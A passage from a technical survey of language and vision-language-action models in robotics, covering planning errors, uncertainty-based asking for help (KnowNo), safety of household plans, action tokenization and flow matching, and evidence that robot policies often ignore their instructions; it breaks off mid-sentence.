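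For GPT-4o in VirtualHome, that share rose from 1.0% with the original prompts to 36.8%. It was 14.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 36.0%, or 18.4% with its extended reasoning switched off. Reasoning may have made this model more likely to fill in whatever the task seemed to need. None of these models is current, and their results vary too much to be a good guide to newer ones.

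A plan can be wrong even if every object in it is present in the scene. When the task was to turn on a washing machine and the scene had only a bathroom and a shower, one model set the goal of turning on the shower. Another model, given the task of picking up a cat, correctly wrote that there was no cat and that the goal was impossible, but then planned to pick up a pair of trousers instead.

Feedback only partly corrected this problem. Chakraborty and colleagues told three small models exactly which objects they had invented and had them try again. The share of invented objects fell from 38.5% to 17.2% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 52.6% to 38.2% for Gemma 2 9B. The models could correct a name but rarely rejected the task when they should have.

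Generated code makes some of these mistakes easier to catch. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) reports programs that referred to a drawer or a ball position that did not exist. The computer stops such a program with an error message, but it gives no such warning when a program refers to the wrong object among those present. In *Robobench* (2025), confusing objects or giving an action the wrong settings accounted for 24% of planning errors.

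### Losing track of the world's state

The world changes as the robot works, so the model has to keep an accurate record of where things are and what has happened to them. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) analyses failed runs by models including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol in two grid-world games, one of which involves pushing boxes onto targets. A grid world is far easier to keep track of than a kitchen, but 85% of the failures still involved incompatible judgments about the state of the game. In 31%, the actions did not pursue the assigned sub-goal, and some runs had both problems. Only 8.4% came from a lack of planning or execution ability. GPT-5.6-sol classified the failures, so the exact shares are uncertain.

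VLMs also have difficulty keeping track of objects across images. *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench, tested 28 VLMs on 699 questions about scenes, sequences of events and plans. The best model, Qwen3.8-Max, answered 75.0% of all questions correctly but only 38.0% of those that required counting objects that reappear in several images. A robot that counts one mug twice may search for a second mug that does not exist. Kimi K3 scored 70.2% overall but 10.0% on planning how to rearrange objects.

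A model that has lost track may also stop too soon. This accounted for 13% of GPT-4o's errors in Yang and colleagues' sample of household failures. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that more recent models also sometimes ended a task before the required state held. For example, an agent may walk to a chair, give the command to sit, and end the task without being seated. A separate program that checks the final state can catch this error, and the researchers used one to score their tests. In a real kitchen, the program would need sensors that can detect that state.

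### Steps that ignore geometry or force

The instruction "Put the cup in the sink" doesn't specify exactly where the cup should go. Huang and colleagues describe a failure in which an object is placed in a valid position on the outer part of a fixture, but the task required it to be in the basin. In another failure they describe, the gripper moves precisely but doesn't grasp the object.

Ten models attempted 157 planning tasks and 182 manipulation tasks. Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks but 41.8% of the manipulation tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best at manipulation, completing 47.8%. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so the gap does not measure geometric ability alone. However, the models also did poorly when tested directly on geometry. When they estimated a camera's position and angle, even the lowest average errors were about a metre and 17 degrees.

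In *EmbodiedBench*, GPT-4o was the best model at manipulation, with a success rate of 28.9%. Planning errors, mainly inaccurate gripper positions, made up 44% of its failures, and perception errors made up another 33%. The benchmark normally provides a labelled box around each object in the image, generated by other software. Removing the boxes lowered GPT-4o's success on basic tasks from 39.6% to 27.1%.

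Having a model review its own work is a less dependable remedy. Huang and colleagues found that a repaired program could run but still fail to complete the task. During self-review, the model sometimes changed a correct judgment to a wrong one.

Errors in force are harder to measure. The commands in *EmbodiedBench* have no setting for force, so the test cannot measure whether a model would choose a light grip. The step "pick up the paper cup" also doesn't specify force, and the robot may crush the cup or let it slip depending on how hard it grips.

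### Ambiguous instructions and asking for help

If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, a robot that picks the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) gave requests like this to a robot in an office kitchen. When the robot always acted on the language model's first choice, 62% of its plans were correct.

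Their method, KnowNo, has the robot ask a person when the model is unsure. The hard part is deciding how unsure it must be, because a model's probabilities may be too high or too low. KnowNo sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases with known answers:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability.
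2. For each of N past cases, the system takes the probability p that the model gave to the correct option and computes a score, 1 − p. A high score means that the model thought the correct option unlikely.
3. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, ε. The system sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is q.
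4. In a new case, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks.

In an example with invented numbers, the model assigned probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10 to the correct option in nine past cases. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.90. For an error rate of 20%, the score to use is number ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8 in this list. That score is 0.65, so the probability threshold is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

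Suppose the robot has to choose between a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.38, both are above the threshold and the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl is above the threshold, so the robot uses it without asking. For a user who wants an error rate of 10%, the ninth score, 0.90, gives a threshold of 0.10. The robot would then ask in both situations, because even 0.15 is above the threshold.

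The guarantee is

P(the system keeps the correct option) ≥ 1 − ε.

This holds because, if the new case is of the same kind as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. The new score therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the system keeps the correct option.

KnowNo can meet its target even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. GPT-3.5 tended to favour certain answer letters, and KnowNo still met its target with that model, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2, the model used in the kitchen.

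In the kitchen trials, the target was 85%, and KnowNo raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87% and the share of completed tasks from 51% to 76%. It asked for help two times out of three, which would annoy most people, although the researchers had deliberately included ambiguous requests. They calibrated the system on 400 cases. For tasks with several steps, it scores the whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step.

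The guarantee depends on several assumptions. New cases must come from the same distribution as the past ones, so calibration in one kitchen may not carry over to another with different objects. The text description of the scene and the person's answer must both be correct. The robot must also be able to carry out the chosen step, and judging by the gap between 87% and 76%, it often could not. The error rate is also an average over all cases. A robot could stay within a 15% error rate and still choose the metal bowl for every microwave request, if such requests were rare enough.

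The planner in *OntoPlan* (2026), which asks for clarification before it plans, also depended heavily on the person's answers. On ten ambiguous tasks, it reached the goal eight times when users answered its questions and once when it received a fixed automatic reply. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends asking for help to robot teams, where an uncertain robot can ask other robots as well as a user.

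### Unsafe plans that read as sensible

A plan can complete the task without an error message and still be dangerous. In one example from *SIMMER*, a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts vegetables for a salad on the unwashed board. Each step looks reasonable on its own. Execution feedback would not detect the mistake, because every action succeeds. A symbolic planner would detect it only if its rules covered contamination.

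Lu and colleagues call such mistakes latent failures and found them in 56% of GPT-5.4's plans, 32% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 29% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Some were harmless, such as leaving the baking powder out of a cake. But depending on the model, 20% to 28% of plans contained a mistake that no later step could undo. Making a model work out the state of the kitchen before each action reduced latent failures by up to 72%.

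Models can often recognise a danger that they fail to plan around. Earlier tests such as *SafeAgentBench* (2024) examined how models respond to hazardous tasks. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) instead used ordinary requests, such as boiling a potato, in kitchens that contained hazards. Nine models first judged whether single actions were safe, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot. They then planned 243 household tasks in scenes with an average of 12 potential hazards. A text description listed every object and its condition, so the models did not have to spot anything in an image. The table gives percentage results for four of the models.

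| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Plans both successful and safe, basic prompt | Plans both successful and safe, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 35.8 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4 | 25.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4 | 25.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | 15.6 | 31.3 |

The best prompts included examples of safe plans and a list of safety guidelines. For Gemini and Claude, they also included an instruction to look for hazards in the finished plan and revise it.

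Gemini recognised single hazards more reliably than it produced safe plans, partly because one lapse makes a whole plan unsafe. If it had handled 12 independent hazards as reliably as it recognised single ones, about 91% of its plans would have been safe. In fact, 37% were safe with the basic prompt and 85% with the best one. The test of single actions included a safety reminder, but the basic planning prompt did not, so much of Gemini's shortfall seems to come from not checking for hazards unless told to.

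The scoring is strict, counting even a cupboard left open as a hazard, but GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also triggered roughly 15% of the high-severity hazards, which include running a microwave with a sponge inside. When GPT-5-mini reviewed its plans for hazards, the share of safe plans rose from 61% to 70%, but the share that completed the task fell from 80% to 61%.

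## Models trained to turn words directly into motion

In the systems described so far, a separate controller usually supplied the details of movement that the plan left out. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces the motor commands itself, so the words can affect the movement only through the network's internal numbers. How well this works depends partly on the form in which the network outputs movement and partly on how much of its language ability it keeps after training on robot data.

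### Movements as tokens

A language model writes by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. The simplest way to make it produce movement is to use some of those tokens as codes for motor commands. Google DeepMind did this with RT-2, the first model to be called a VLA. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) represents an action as eight numbers: three for translation, three for rotation, one for the gripper and one that signals the end of the task. It divides the range of each of the first seven into 256 equal bins.

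In the first row of the mug table, the gripper moves 1.5 cm forward. Suppose that the forward range runs from −5 to 5 cm, an invented figure. The conversion then works as follows:

1. The value 1.5 lies 6.5 cm above the bottom of a 10 cm range. Multiplying 6.5/10 by 256 gives 166.4, so the value falls in bin 166, counting from zero.
2. The model learns to output the token for 166. One of the two VLMs that the researchers used already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. In the other, they overwrote the 256 least-used tokens.
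3. When the robot acts, a program converts 166 back to the middle of its bin, which is 1.504 cm.

The error is 0.004 cm here and never exceeds 0.02 cm. A complete action is a short string, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255" in one of Brohan and colleagues' examples. During robot tasks, the system restricts the model to action tokens so that the model cannot output a sentence by mistake.

Tests of RT-2 showed that knowledge from the web can influence a robot's motor commands. An earlier model, RT-1, learned from the same robot data but did not start from a VLM. Both succeeded in over 90% of trials on tasks from their training. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. Some instructions, such as moving an apple to the number 3 or a can onto a picture of a heart, depended on knowledge missing from the robot data. On these, the best version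 of RT-2 succeeded 60% of the time and RT-1 17%.

RT-2 did not learn any new movements from the web data. Brohan and colleagues note that it performed poorly at grasping objects by a particular part, such as the handle. It would probably have struggled with the mug, even though the word "handle" appeared many times in its VLM's training data.

### Compressing a chunk of movement

Binning works badly when a robot needs many commands a second. The mug chunk takes 70 tokens, one for each number in the table, but folding a shirt with two arms at 50 commands a second takes 700 tokens for every second of movement. Most of those tokens nearly repeat the value from the step before, so a model can do well in training by copying earlier tokens without learning much about the task. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) trained policies with binned actions to fold shirts and clear tables,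 and the policies made no progress on either task.

Their method, FAST, compresses the chunk first, much as JPEG compresses a photograph:

1. It rescales each dimension so that nearly all values in the training data lie between −1 and 1.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each dimension. This rewrites a sequence of H values as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast. In its usual form, the amount of wave k is C_k = s_k Σ aₙ cos(π(2n + 1)k / 2H), where n runs from 0 to H − 1, s₀ is √(1/H) and every other s_k is √(2/H).
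3. It multiplies each amount by 10 and rounds it to a whole number, so the small ones become zero.
4. It puts the results in a single list, beginning with the slowest wave for every dimension.
5. It replaces common runs in the list with single tokens, using byte-pair encoding, a method that language models use to compress text.

The forward column of the mug table is 1.5, 1.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and then five zeros. If the range is −2 to 2 cm, rescaling halves each number. The transform then gives 0.85, 0.92, 0.33, −0.06 and −0.08, followed by five values close to zero. Multiplying and rounding these gives 9, 9, 3, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Reversing the steps recovers every movement to within a millimetre, but the errors add up and the gripper ends about 3 mm too far forward.

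The saving grows with the number of commands per second. The table shows the average number of tokens Pertsch and colleagues needed for one second of movement.

| Robot data | Values per command | Commands per second | Tokens with bins | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 dataset | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID dataset | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

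With FAST, the same kind of model learned both tasks that it had failed to learn with binning, but the tokens are harder to interpret. In RT-2, a person who knows the ranges can read 166 in the second position as "1.5 cm forward". A FAST token can stand for a mixture of waves in several dimensions, so it has no such meaning by itself. Later methods have tried to give the codes more structure. *ActionPiece* (2026), for instance, trains its codes to preserve the physical order of movements, so that neighbouring codes produce similar movements.

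### Generating continuous movement

Generating action tokens one at a time is slow. Pertsch and colleagues measured about 750 milliseconds of computing for one second of movement with FAST, compared with about 100 milliseconds for π₀, which doesn't generate action tokens. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built π₀ by adding an "action expert" of 300 million parameters to a VLM with 3 billion. The expert reads the VLM's internal activations and generates a whole chunk of actions at once. It starts with random numbers and turns them into motor commands in ten steps, using a method called flow matching.

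For training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk A and draws random noise ε of the same size. It blends them as A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the demonstrated chunk. The network receives the blend together with o, which stands for the images, the instruction and the robot's state. Training minimises

L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(A^τ, o, τ) − (A − ε)‖²,

where v_θ is the network's output and E is the average over demonstrations, noise and values of τ. In words, the network learns which way, and how far, to shift each number in a noisy chunk to turn it into what the demonstrator did. Black and colleagues print the difference as ε − A, but their own rule for generating actions requires A − ε. Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Actions*, write it that way.

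Suppose the demonstrated value is 1.5 and the noise is −0.5. The difference is 2.0, which is the correct output at every blend of the two. To generate an action, the expert starts at −0.5 and adds a tenth of its output ten times. If it outputs 2.0 each time, the value rises by 0.2 per step and reaches 1.5.

If half the demonstrators grip a mug by the handle and half by the rim, flow matching can reproduce both grips, because different starting noise leads to different chunks. A simpler method is to train a network to output the commands directly and penalise the squared error, but this favours a position between the two grips, where the fingers may not hold the mug properly. With flow matching, if the network ignores the word "handle", the noise may decide which grip the robot uses.

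The instruction reaches the expert only through the VLM's activations. In NEO-VLA, a November 2026 model with 40 layers in its VLM and a similar expert, Fan and colleagues hid the instruction from the expert at one layer at a time and measured how much the action changed. Hiding it at the first layer, where the network has not yet combined the words with the image, changed the action most, and there was a smaller peak near layer 17. The expert seems to rely a good deal on words the VLM has barely processed, although in each test it still had access to the instruction at the other layers.

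### Movements as sentences

Bins, FAST tokens and flow matching all require a VLM to support a kind of output that was absent from its original training. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) instead describes movements in ordinary language. A program converts each chunk in the training data into phrases made of a verb, a direction, a whole number and a unit. The mug chunk would become "move forward 5 cm, move right 2 cm, move down 2 cm, rotate counterclockwise 20 degrees".

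A VLM already has useful associations with words such as "left" and "forward", so learning to predict phrases like "move left 5 cm" should disturb its existing knowledge less than learning arbitrary codes. The phrases also carry over between robots, since each describes the same motion on any arm, even if the joints have to turn differently to produce it.

Phrases leave out detail. The gripper in the mug example descends 4.3 cm and then lifts the mug 2.5 cm, but the phrase gives only the net movement, 2 cm down. Zha and colleagues therefore pair the VLM with a flow-matching expert that learns the exact commands.

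The resulting model, LAP-3B, has the same structure as π₀.₅, but its VLM learns to predict phrases instead of FAST tokens. The researchers trained both kinds of model on the same data and tested them on three arms that neither had encountered. LAP-3B succeeded in over half of the trials on average, about twice as often as the strongest alternative. Every published VLA they tested failed on the new arms. Writing movements in ordinary characters is not enough, since a version that wrote them as strings of digits hardly moved even on a familiar robot. The researchers think this version learned to predict only small movements.

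The researchers also used the phrases to train the VLM to connect words to physical change. They showed it images from before and after a movement and trained it to write the phrase describing that movement. This further raised success on the two robots they tested.

The phrases affect what LAP-3B's VLM learns, but they do not control the robot. The researchers prevent the expert from reading them during training, and during a task only the expert's output drives the robot, 25 times a second. No phrase exists at run time for a person to read or change. VLM2VLA, an earlier system that did write movements as language while running, produced only one output every five seconds, according to Zha and colleagues.

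*CLAP* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model writes a short phrase, such as "move forward 3 cm, tilt right 1 degree, close gripper", followed by numeric tokens for the precise commands. Because the model generates the numbers after the phrase, the phrase can influence them. But the model can also derive both directly from the image, so only an intervention would show how much the phrase matters. *LA4VLA* (2026) includes an early stage of training that pairs language with actions and leaves out the images, so the model has only the words to determine the movement.

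### Losing and keeping language ability

Training on robot data changes the parameters that store what the VLM learned from the web. If the training score depends only on motor commands, training does not penalise the model for forgetting how to answer a question or recognise a spoon. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, suspect that a new action expert makes the forgetting worse. Its parameters start out random, so the corrections it passes back to the VLM early in training are a poor guide to what the VLM should learn.

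In one of their tests, a person told a robot running π₀ to put a spoon in a bin, but it grasped a piece of trash instead. Pertsch and colleagues had also found that π₀ often ignored instructions in tests based on the DROID dataset. A version trained with FAST tokens followed them more closely.

One remedy is to freeze the VLM and train only the expert. Driess and colleagues report 0% success with this method, because the VLM had learned nothing about controlling robots. But NEO-VLA reached 90.9% on LIBERO with its VLM frozen, compared with 95.3% when the researchers trained the whole model. LIBERO's standard tasks closely resemble their training data, which may make them easier for a frozen model.

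Driess and colleagues' own remedy is knowledge insulation. They train the VLM to predict FAST tokens and, at the same time, to answer ordinary questions about images. The expert learns continuous commands by flow matching and reads the VLM's activations, but the training program blocks its corrections from reaching the VLM. The total loss is

L = L_tokens + α L_flow,

where L_tokens is the error in predicting both words and FAST tokens, and α sets the weight of the flow-matching error. During a task, the robot needs only the expert's commands, so it avoids the delay of writing FAST tokens.

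Preventing the action error from changing the VLM may not be essential. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) presents ERVLA, which uses no FAST tokens and lets the action error change the VLM. It succeeds in 86.9% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, the variant with changed cameras, lighting and layouts. NEO-VLA also lets the action error change its VLM and scores 89.7%. Both models continue to learn from text during robot training, ERVLA from written reasoning about the robot's task and NEO-VLA from general image questions. Learning from this text may be a large part of what protects the VLM.

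Co-training mixes robot data with ordinary image and text data, and RT-2 provided early evidence that it helps. On unfamiliar objects and scenes, co-training raised the largest model's success rate from 52% to 63%. For a model about a tenth of the size, the rate rose only from 42% to 44%.

NEO-VLA shows a much larger effect. Fan and colleagues trained one version on robot data alone and another on robot data plus general image questions. They tested both on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark, where the robots learned tasks in plain scenes and then performed them in scenes with randomised surroundings. The co-trained version succeeded 69.4% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the version trained on robot data alone. It also scored within 1.5 points of the original VLM on five tests of image understanding, while the robot-only version could no longer write valid text.

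The losses of text and robustness occurred together, but this does not prove that one caused the other. Extra images could make a model less sensitive to changes of scenery regardless of any change in its language. The comparison also covers only the randomised scenes, so the action-only version may have learned some tasks poorly to begin with. Co-training does not always help this much. Kadam and Parsa report that web data mainly helped π₀.₅ with objects missing from its robot data and had no statistically significant effect on its overall success.

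A VLM that reasons better about robot tasks does not necessarily make a VLA that controls a robot better. *RoboAlign* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) built VLAs from several VLMs that other teams had trained to reason about robot tasks. RoboBrain 2.0 had the highest reasoning scores of these VLMs, but the VLA built from it had the lowest success rate on LIBERO.

Keeping the VLM's language ability also doesn't ensure that the robot uses its instruction. On LIBERO-PRO, NEO-VLA succeeded in 98.0% of trials when Fan and colleagues reworded the instructions, but in only 6.3% when they changed the task. A policy that ignored its instruction and followed a shortcut would also do well with reworded instructions, because the correct movement stays the same.

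### What the leading developers use

Physical Intelligence's current designs combine most of these methods. The company's paper π*₀.₆ (2025) describes π₀.₆, which has a 4-billion-parameter VLM and an 860-million-parameter action expert. The expert uses flow matching to produce joint angles and gripper commands at 50 steps a second. Training uses knowledge insulation, FAST tokens and web data. While running, the model also writes the next subtask as text, which it updates less often than the movement. According to Kadam and Parsa, π₀.₇ adds images of intermediate goals, which a small world model generates.

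NVIDIA's GR00T N1 pairs a slow VLM with a fast action module that generates movement by diffusion, a method closely related to flow matching. The VLM passes internal features to this module instead of text that a person could inspect. A later version, GR00T N1.7, learned from 20,000 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view. NVIDIA's latest model, GR00T 2, is a world action model, which predicts changes in the scene as well as actions.

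Google DeepMind has disclosed less about how its robot models produce movement. Kadam and Parsa report that the original Gemini Robotics runs a VLM in the cloud and a decoder on the robot, but that its paper does not explain how the two are connected or trained. Gemini Robotics 1.5 alternates between written reasoning and actions. It also uses a technique called Motion Transfer to learn from different robot bodies, but Google DeepMind has not published a description of the design either.

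## When the instruction does not decide what the robot does

A VLA can succeed without using the words of its instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA twice on the same demonstrations, once with the instructions and once with them masked. Both versions were tested on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen work such as putting a can in a drawer. The version trained with instructions succeeded in 47.8% of trials and the version trained without them in 44.6%. With 50 trials per task, chance alone could produce a gap that small.

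The same comparison on LIBERO shows when the instruction matters. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, parsed LIBERO's task definition files to find what information the robot must get from the instruction in each suite. The table lists their findings beside the success rates that Lian and colleagues measured.

| Suite | Scenes | What the instruction must supply | Success without instructions (%) | Success with instructions (%) |
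|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 10 | Which object goes in the basket | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Spatial | 1 | Which of two identical bowls goes on the plate | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Long | 9 | Little, because the scene fixes the task | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Goal | 1 | The goal itself | 9.8 | 97.4 |

The Goal suite is the only one in which the policy needs the instruction to know which task to perform. Its ten tasks share one starting arrangement, so a policy that always performed the same task would succeed 10% of the time, which is almost exactly what the version without instructions scored. The instructions in the Object and Spatial suites name a particular object or bowl, but each task starts from its own arrangement, so the policy can identify the task from the image. Averaged over the four suites, the version without instructions still scored 71.4%.

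*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained policies depend on their instructions by leaving the instructions out at test time. On LIBERO, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 69.1%, that of π₀.₅ from 96.9% to 51.7%, and that of π₀ from 94.2% to 18.5%. π₀'s drop does not prove that it had understood the words, because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input that may itself disrupt a policy. OpenVLA-OFT's result is easier to interpret, because it completed about two thirds of the tasks without an instruction and so cannot have needed one for most of them.

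### Why ignoring the instruction costs so little in training

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, derive a limit on how much a policy loses in training by ignoring its instructions. The limit depends on H(ℓ | v), the entropy of the instruction ℓ given the image v. Entropy measures uncertainty, here in bits, and it is zero if the image gives the instruction away. A robot recording pairs many images with a single instruction, and nearly the same image rarely appears elsewhere with a different one. The researchers therefore assume that H(ℓ | v) is at most some small number ε. The argument has three steps:

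1. Training maximises the probability of the demonstrated actions a. The lowest average loss a policy can reach is H(a | v, ℓ) if it uses the image and the instruction, and H(a | v) if it uses only the image. Call these L_VLA and L_VA.
2. The difference between them is the information that the instruction adds about the action once the image is known, I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ).
3. This quantity is symmetric, so it also equals H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a). The second term cannot be negative, so the difference is at most H(ℓ | v), and therefore at most ε.

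The result is

L_VLA ≤ L_VA ≤ L_VLA + ε.

Suppose 99 of every 100 mug demonstrations have the instruction to grip the handle and one has the instruction to grip the rim, in otherwise identical scenes. Then H(ℓ | v) is about 0.08 bits, and a policy that ignores the words loses at most that much on average. If the demonstrations were split evenly, it could lose one bit. Most of the 0.08 bits comes from the single rim demonstration, which this policy gets almost entirely wrong.

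The bound describes how much a policy loses by taking the shortcut, but not whether it will take it. Xu and colleagues argue that training favours the image-only solution because it is simpler, especially when the action module starts from random parameters. The outcome also depends on the model. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from a different camera angle, and then swapped the angles. In 99% of these trials, π₀ attempted the task originally paired with the camera angle instead of the one in the instruction. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did so with the same training data, although it completed only 10% of the instructed tasks. Giving SmolVLA a different VLM generally made it worse.

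More varied data does not remove the problem by itself. On two large collections of real robot recordings, Lian and colleagues measured a training loss of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these values comparable, though the first is about 60% higher. In a simulator whose scenes looked different from the recordings, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the policy with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of trials, so it evidently benefited from them there.

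### A familiar scene triggers a familiar task

Giving a robot a new task in a familiar scene can reveal whether it relies on the scene. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF for this purpose. It keeps LIBERO's layouts but assigns 50 other feasible tasks, some involving objects that were only in the background of the training demonstrations or did not appear in them at all. The researchers recorded how often each policy completed the new task and how often it carried out the old one instead.

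| Policy | Touched the requested object (%) | Completed the requested task (%) | Completed the old task instead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π₀ | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π₀.₅ | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The old task's object seems to attract the arm. On 15 of the tasks, the researchers removed that object and kept the instruction unchanged. Average success across the three policies rose from 20% to 40%, and the share of trials in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. Since success was still only 40%, the policies must also fail for other reasons, perhaps because they have trouble grasping objects they had not practised on.

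π₀.₅ made the same kind of error on a real arm. For most scenes, Fang and colleagues gave it 20 demonstrations of one task and a single demonstration of each alternative. In one scene with three identical white cups, most of the training was on the middle cup. When they asked for the left or right cup, the gripper touched the correct one in 20% and 30% of trials.

### A word triggers a motion

A policy can also respond to a word without connecting it to anything in the image. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test with a red object and a blue one, placed one above the other. Instructions referred to an object by position ("top", "bottom") or by colour. The training data included every object and location, but the test combined them with the instructions in new ways. The table shows how often each policy grasped the correct object.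 Guessing would give 50%.

| Policy | "Top" (%) | "Bottom" (%) | "Red" (%) | "Blue" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π₀.₅ | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

GR00T-N1.6 scored lower on colour than a policy that ignores the words, which would be right about half the time over the two colours, whichever object it tended to take. GR00T-N1.6 responded to the colour words consistently but wrongly. In training, the red object had been the lower one, and the policy had apparently learned that "red" means "move down". When the instruction was to take the red object and that object was on top, the policy still moved down and took the blue one.

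Being-H0.5, by contrast, tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction, so it seemed to follow instructions that used "top" or "red". π₀.₅ performed close to chance and often stopped partway. The researchers hypothesize that the word and the image pulled the arm in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

### An instruction retrieves an old movement

In most robot training data, each instruction also goes with a narrow range of movements, because the object it names always starts in roughly the same place. A policy can then learn to associate the instruction with a location without learning to find the object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests to distinguish this from reliance on the scene. The table shows where the gripper would go under each explanation, using two groceries from LIBERO's Object suite.

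| What guides the arm | "Pick up the soup", after the soup and butter swap places | "Pick up the butter", in the soup scene with nothing moved |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | The soup's old place | The soup's place |
| A remembered place for the named object | The soup's old place | The butter's place in its own demonstrations |
| The object in the image | The soup | The butter |

Six policies took the tests on five tasks, and the researchers recorded where the gripper first closed. After the swap, five policies almost always went to the old place, and the sixth, π₀.₅, reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 trials. The policies differed more when the request changed. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went where the scene's original task would have taken them. π₀, π₀-FAST (a version of π₀ that outputs FAST tokens) and, in most trials, π₀.₅ went to where the requested object had stood in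 training.

In these tests, π₀.₅ usually followed the instruction to a remembered place, but in LIBERO-CF it usually carried out the task it had been trained on in that scene. Many LIBERO-CF requests involve objects that the policy was never trained to pick up in LIBERO, so it may have had no remembered place to go to.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines what a robot does when it fails. The study changed the instructions or the scenes in 381 trials with π₀.₅ and labelled the robot's behaviour. In 52% of trials the policy repeated the original task, and in another 15% it performed some other task from its training. When asked to put a plate on a cabinet, for example, it smoothly put the usual bowl there. It did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27% of trials, and its movement was incoherent in only 4%. A second person labelled 117 of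 the trials and mostly agreed on which behaviour was familiar. GR00T-N1.7 repeated familiar behaviour slightly more often, in 73% of trials.

In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the gripper adjusted to the shift and reached the wrong object accurately, so the arm was not replaying fixed coordinates. The instruction had selected the general destination of the movement, and vision then guided the details.

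An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this account. At every step, they replaced the internal state that π₀.₅'s action module reads with one computed from another task's instruction and first image, while keeping the real scene the same. The arm ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 when they did not replace the state. It never completed the other task, which is unsurprising because the replacement also left the action module without a current image. The internal state therefore influences which object the arm moves toward, but because the experiment changed the instruction and image together, it can't isolate the effect of the instruction.

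### Finding the object but reaching elsewhere

When an arm returns to an object's old place, the policy may have failed to find the object in the new image, or it may have found it and gone to the old place anyway. Zhang and colleagues distinguished these cases by examining attention, the mechanism by which a network updates its numbers for one token using those of other tokens. In the VLM behind the π models, the tokens for an object's name attend strongly to the part of the image that shows the object. After the researchers moved a wine bottle, the attention from "wine bottle" followed it in π₀.₅ but not in π₀ or π₀-FAST. This difference existed before the models were trained on LIBERO. π₀.₅ may have kept this ability because its earlier training used knowledge insulation and ordinary image-and-text data.

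Attention alone does not show that the information affects the movement. The instruction can influence π₀.₅'s actions by two routes, and the researchers blocked each in turn:

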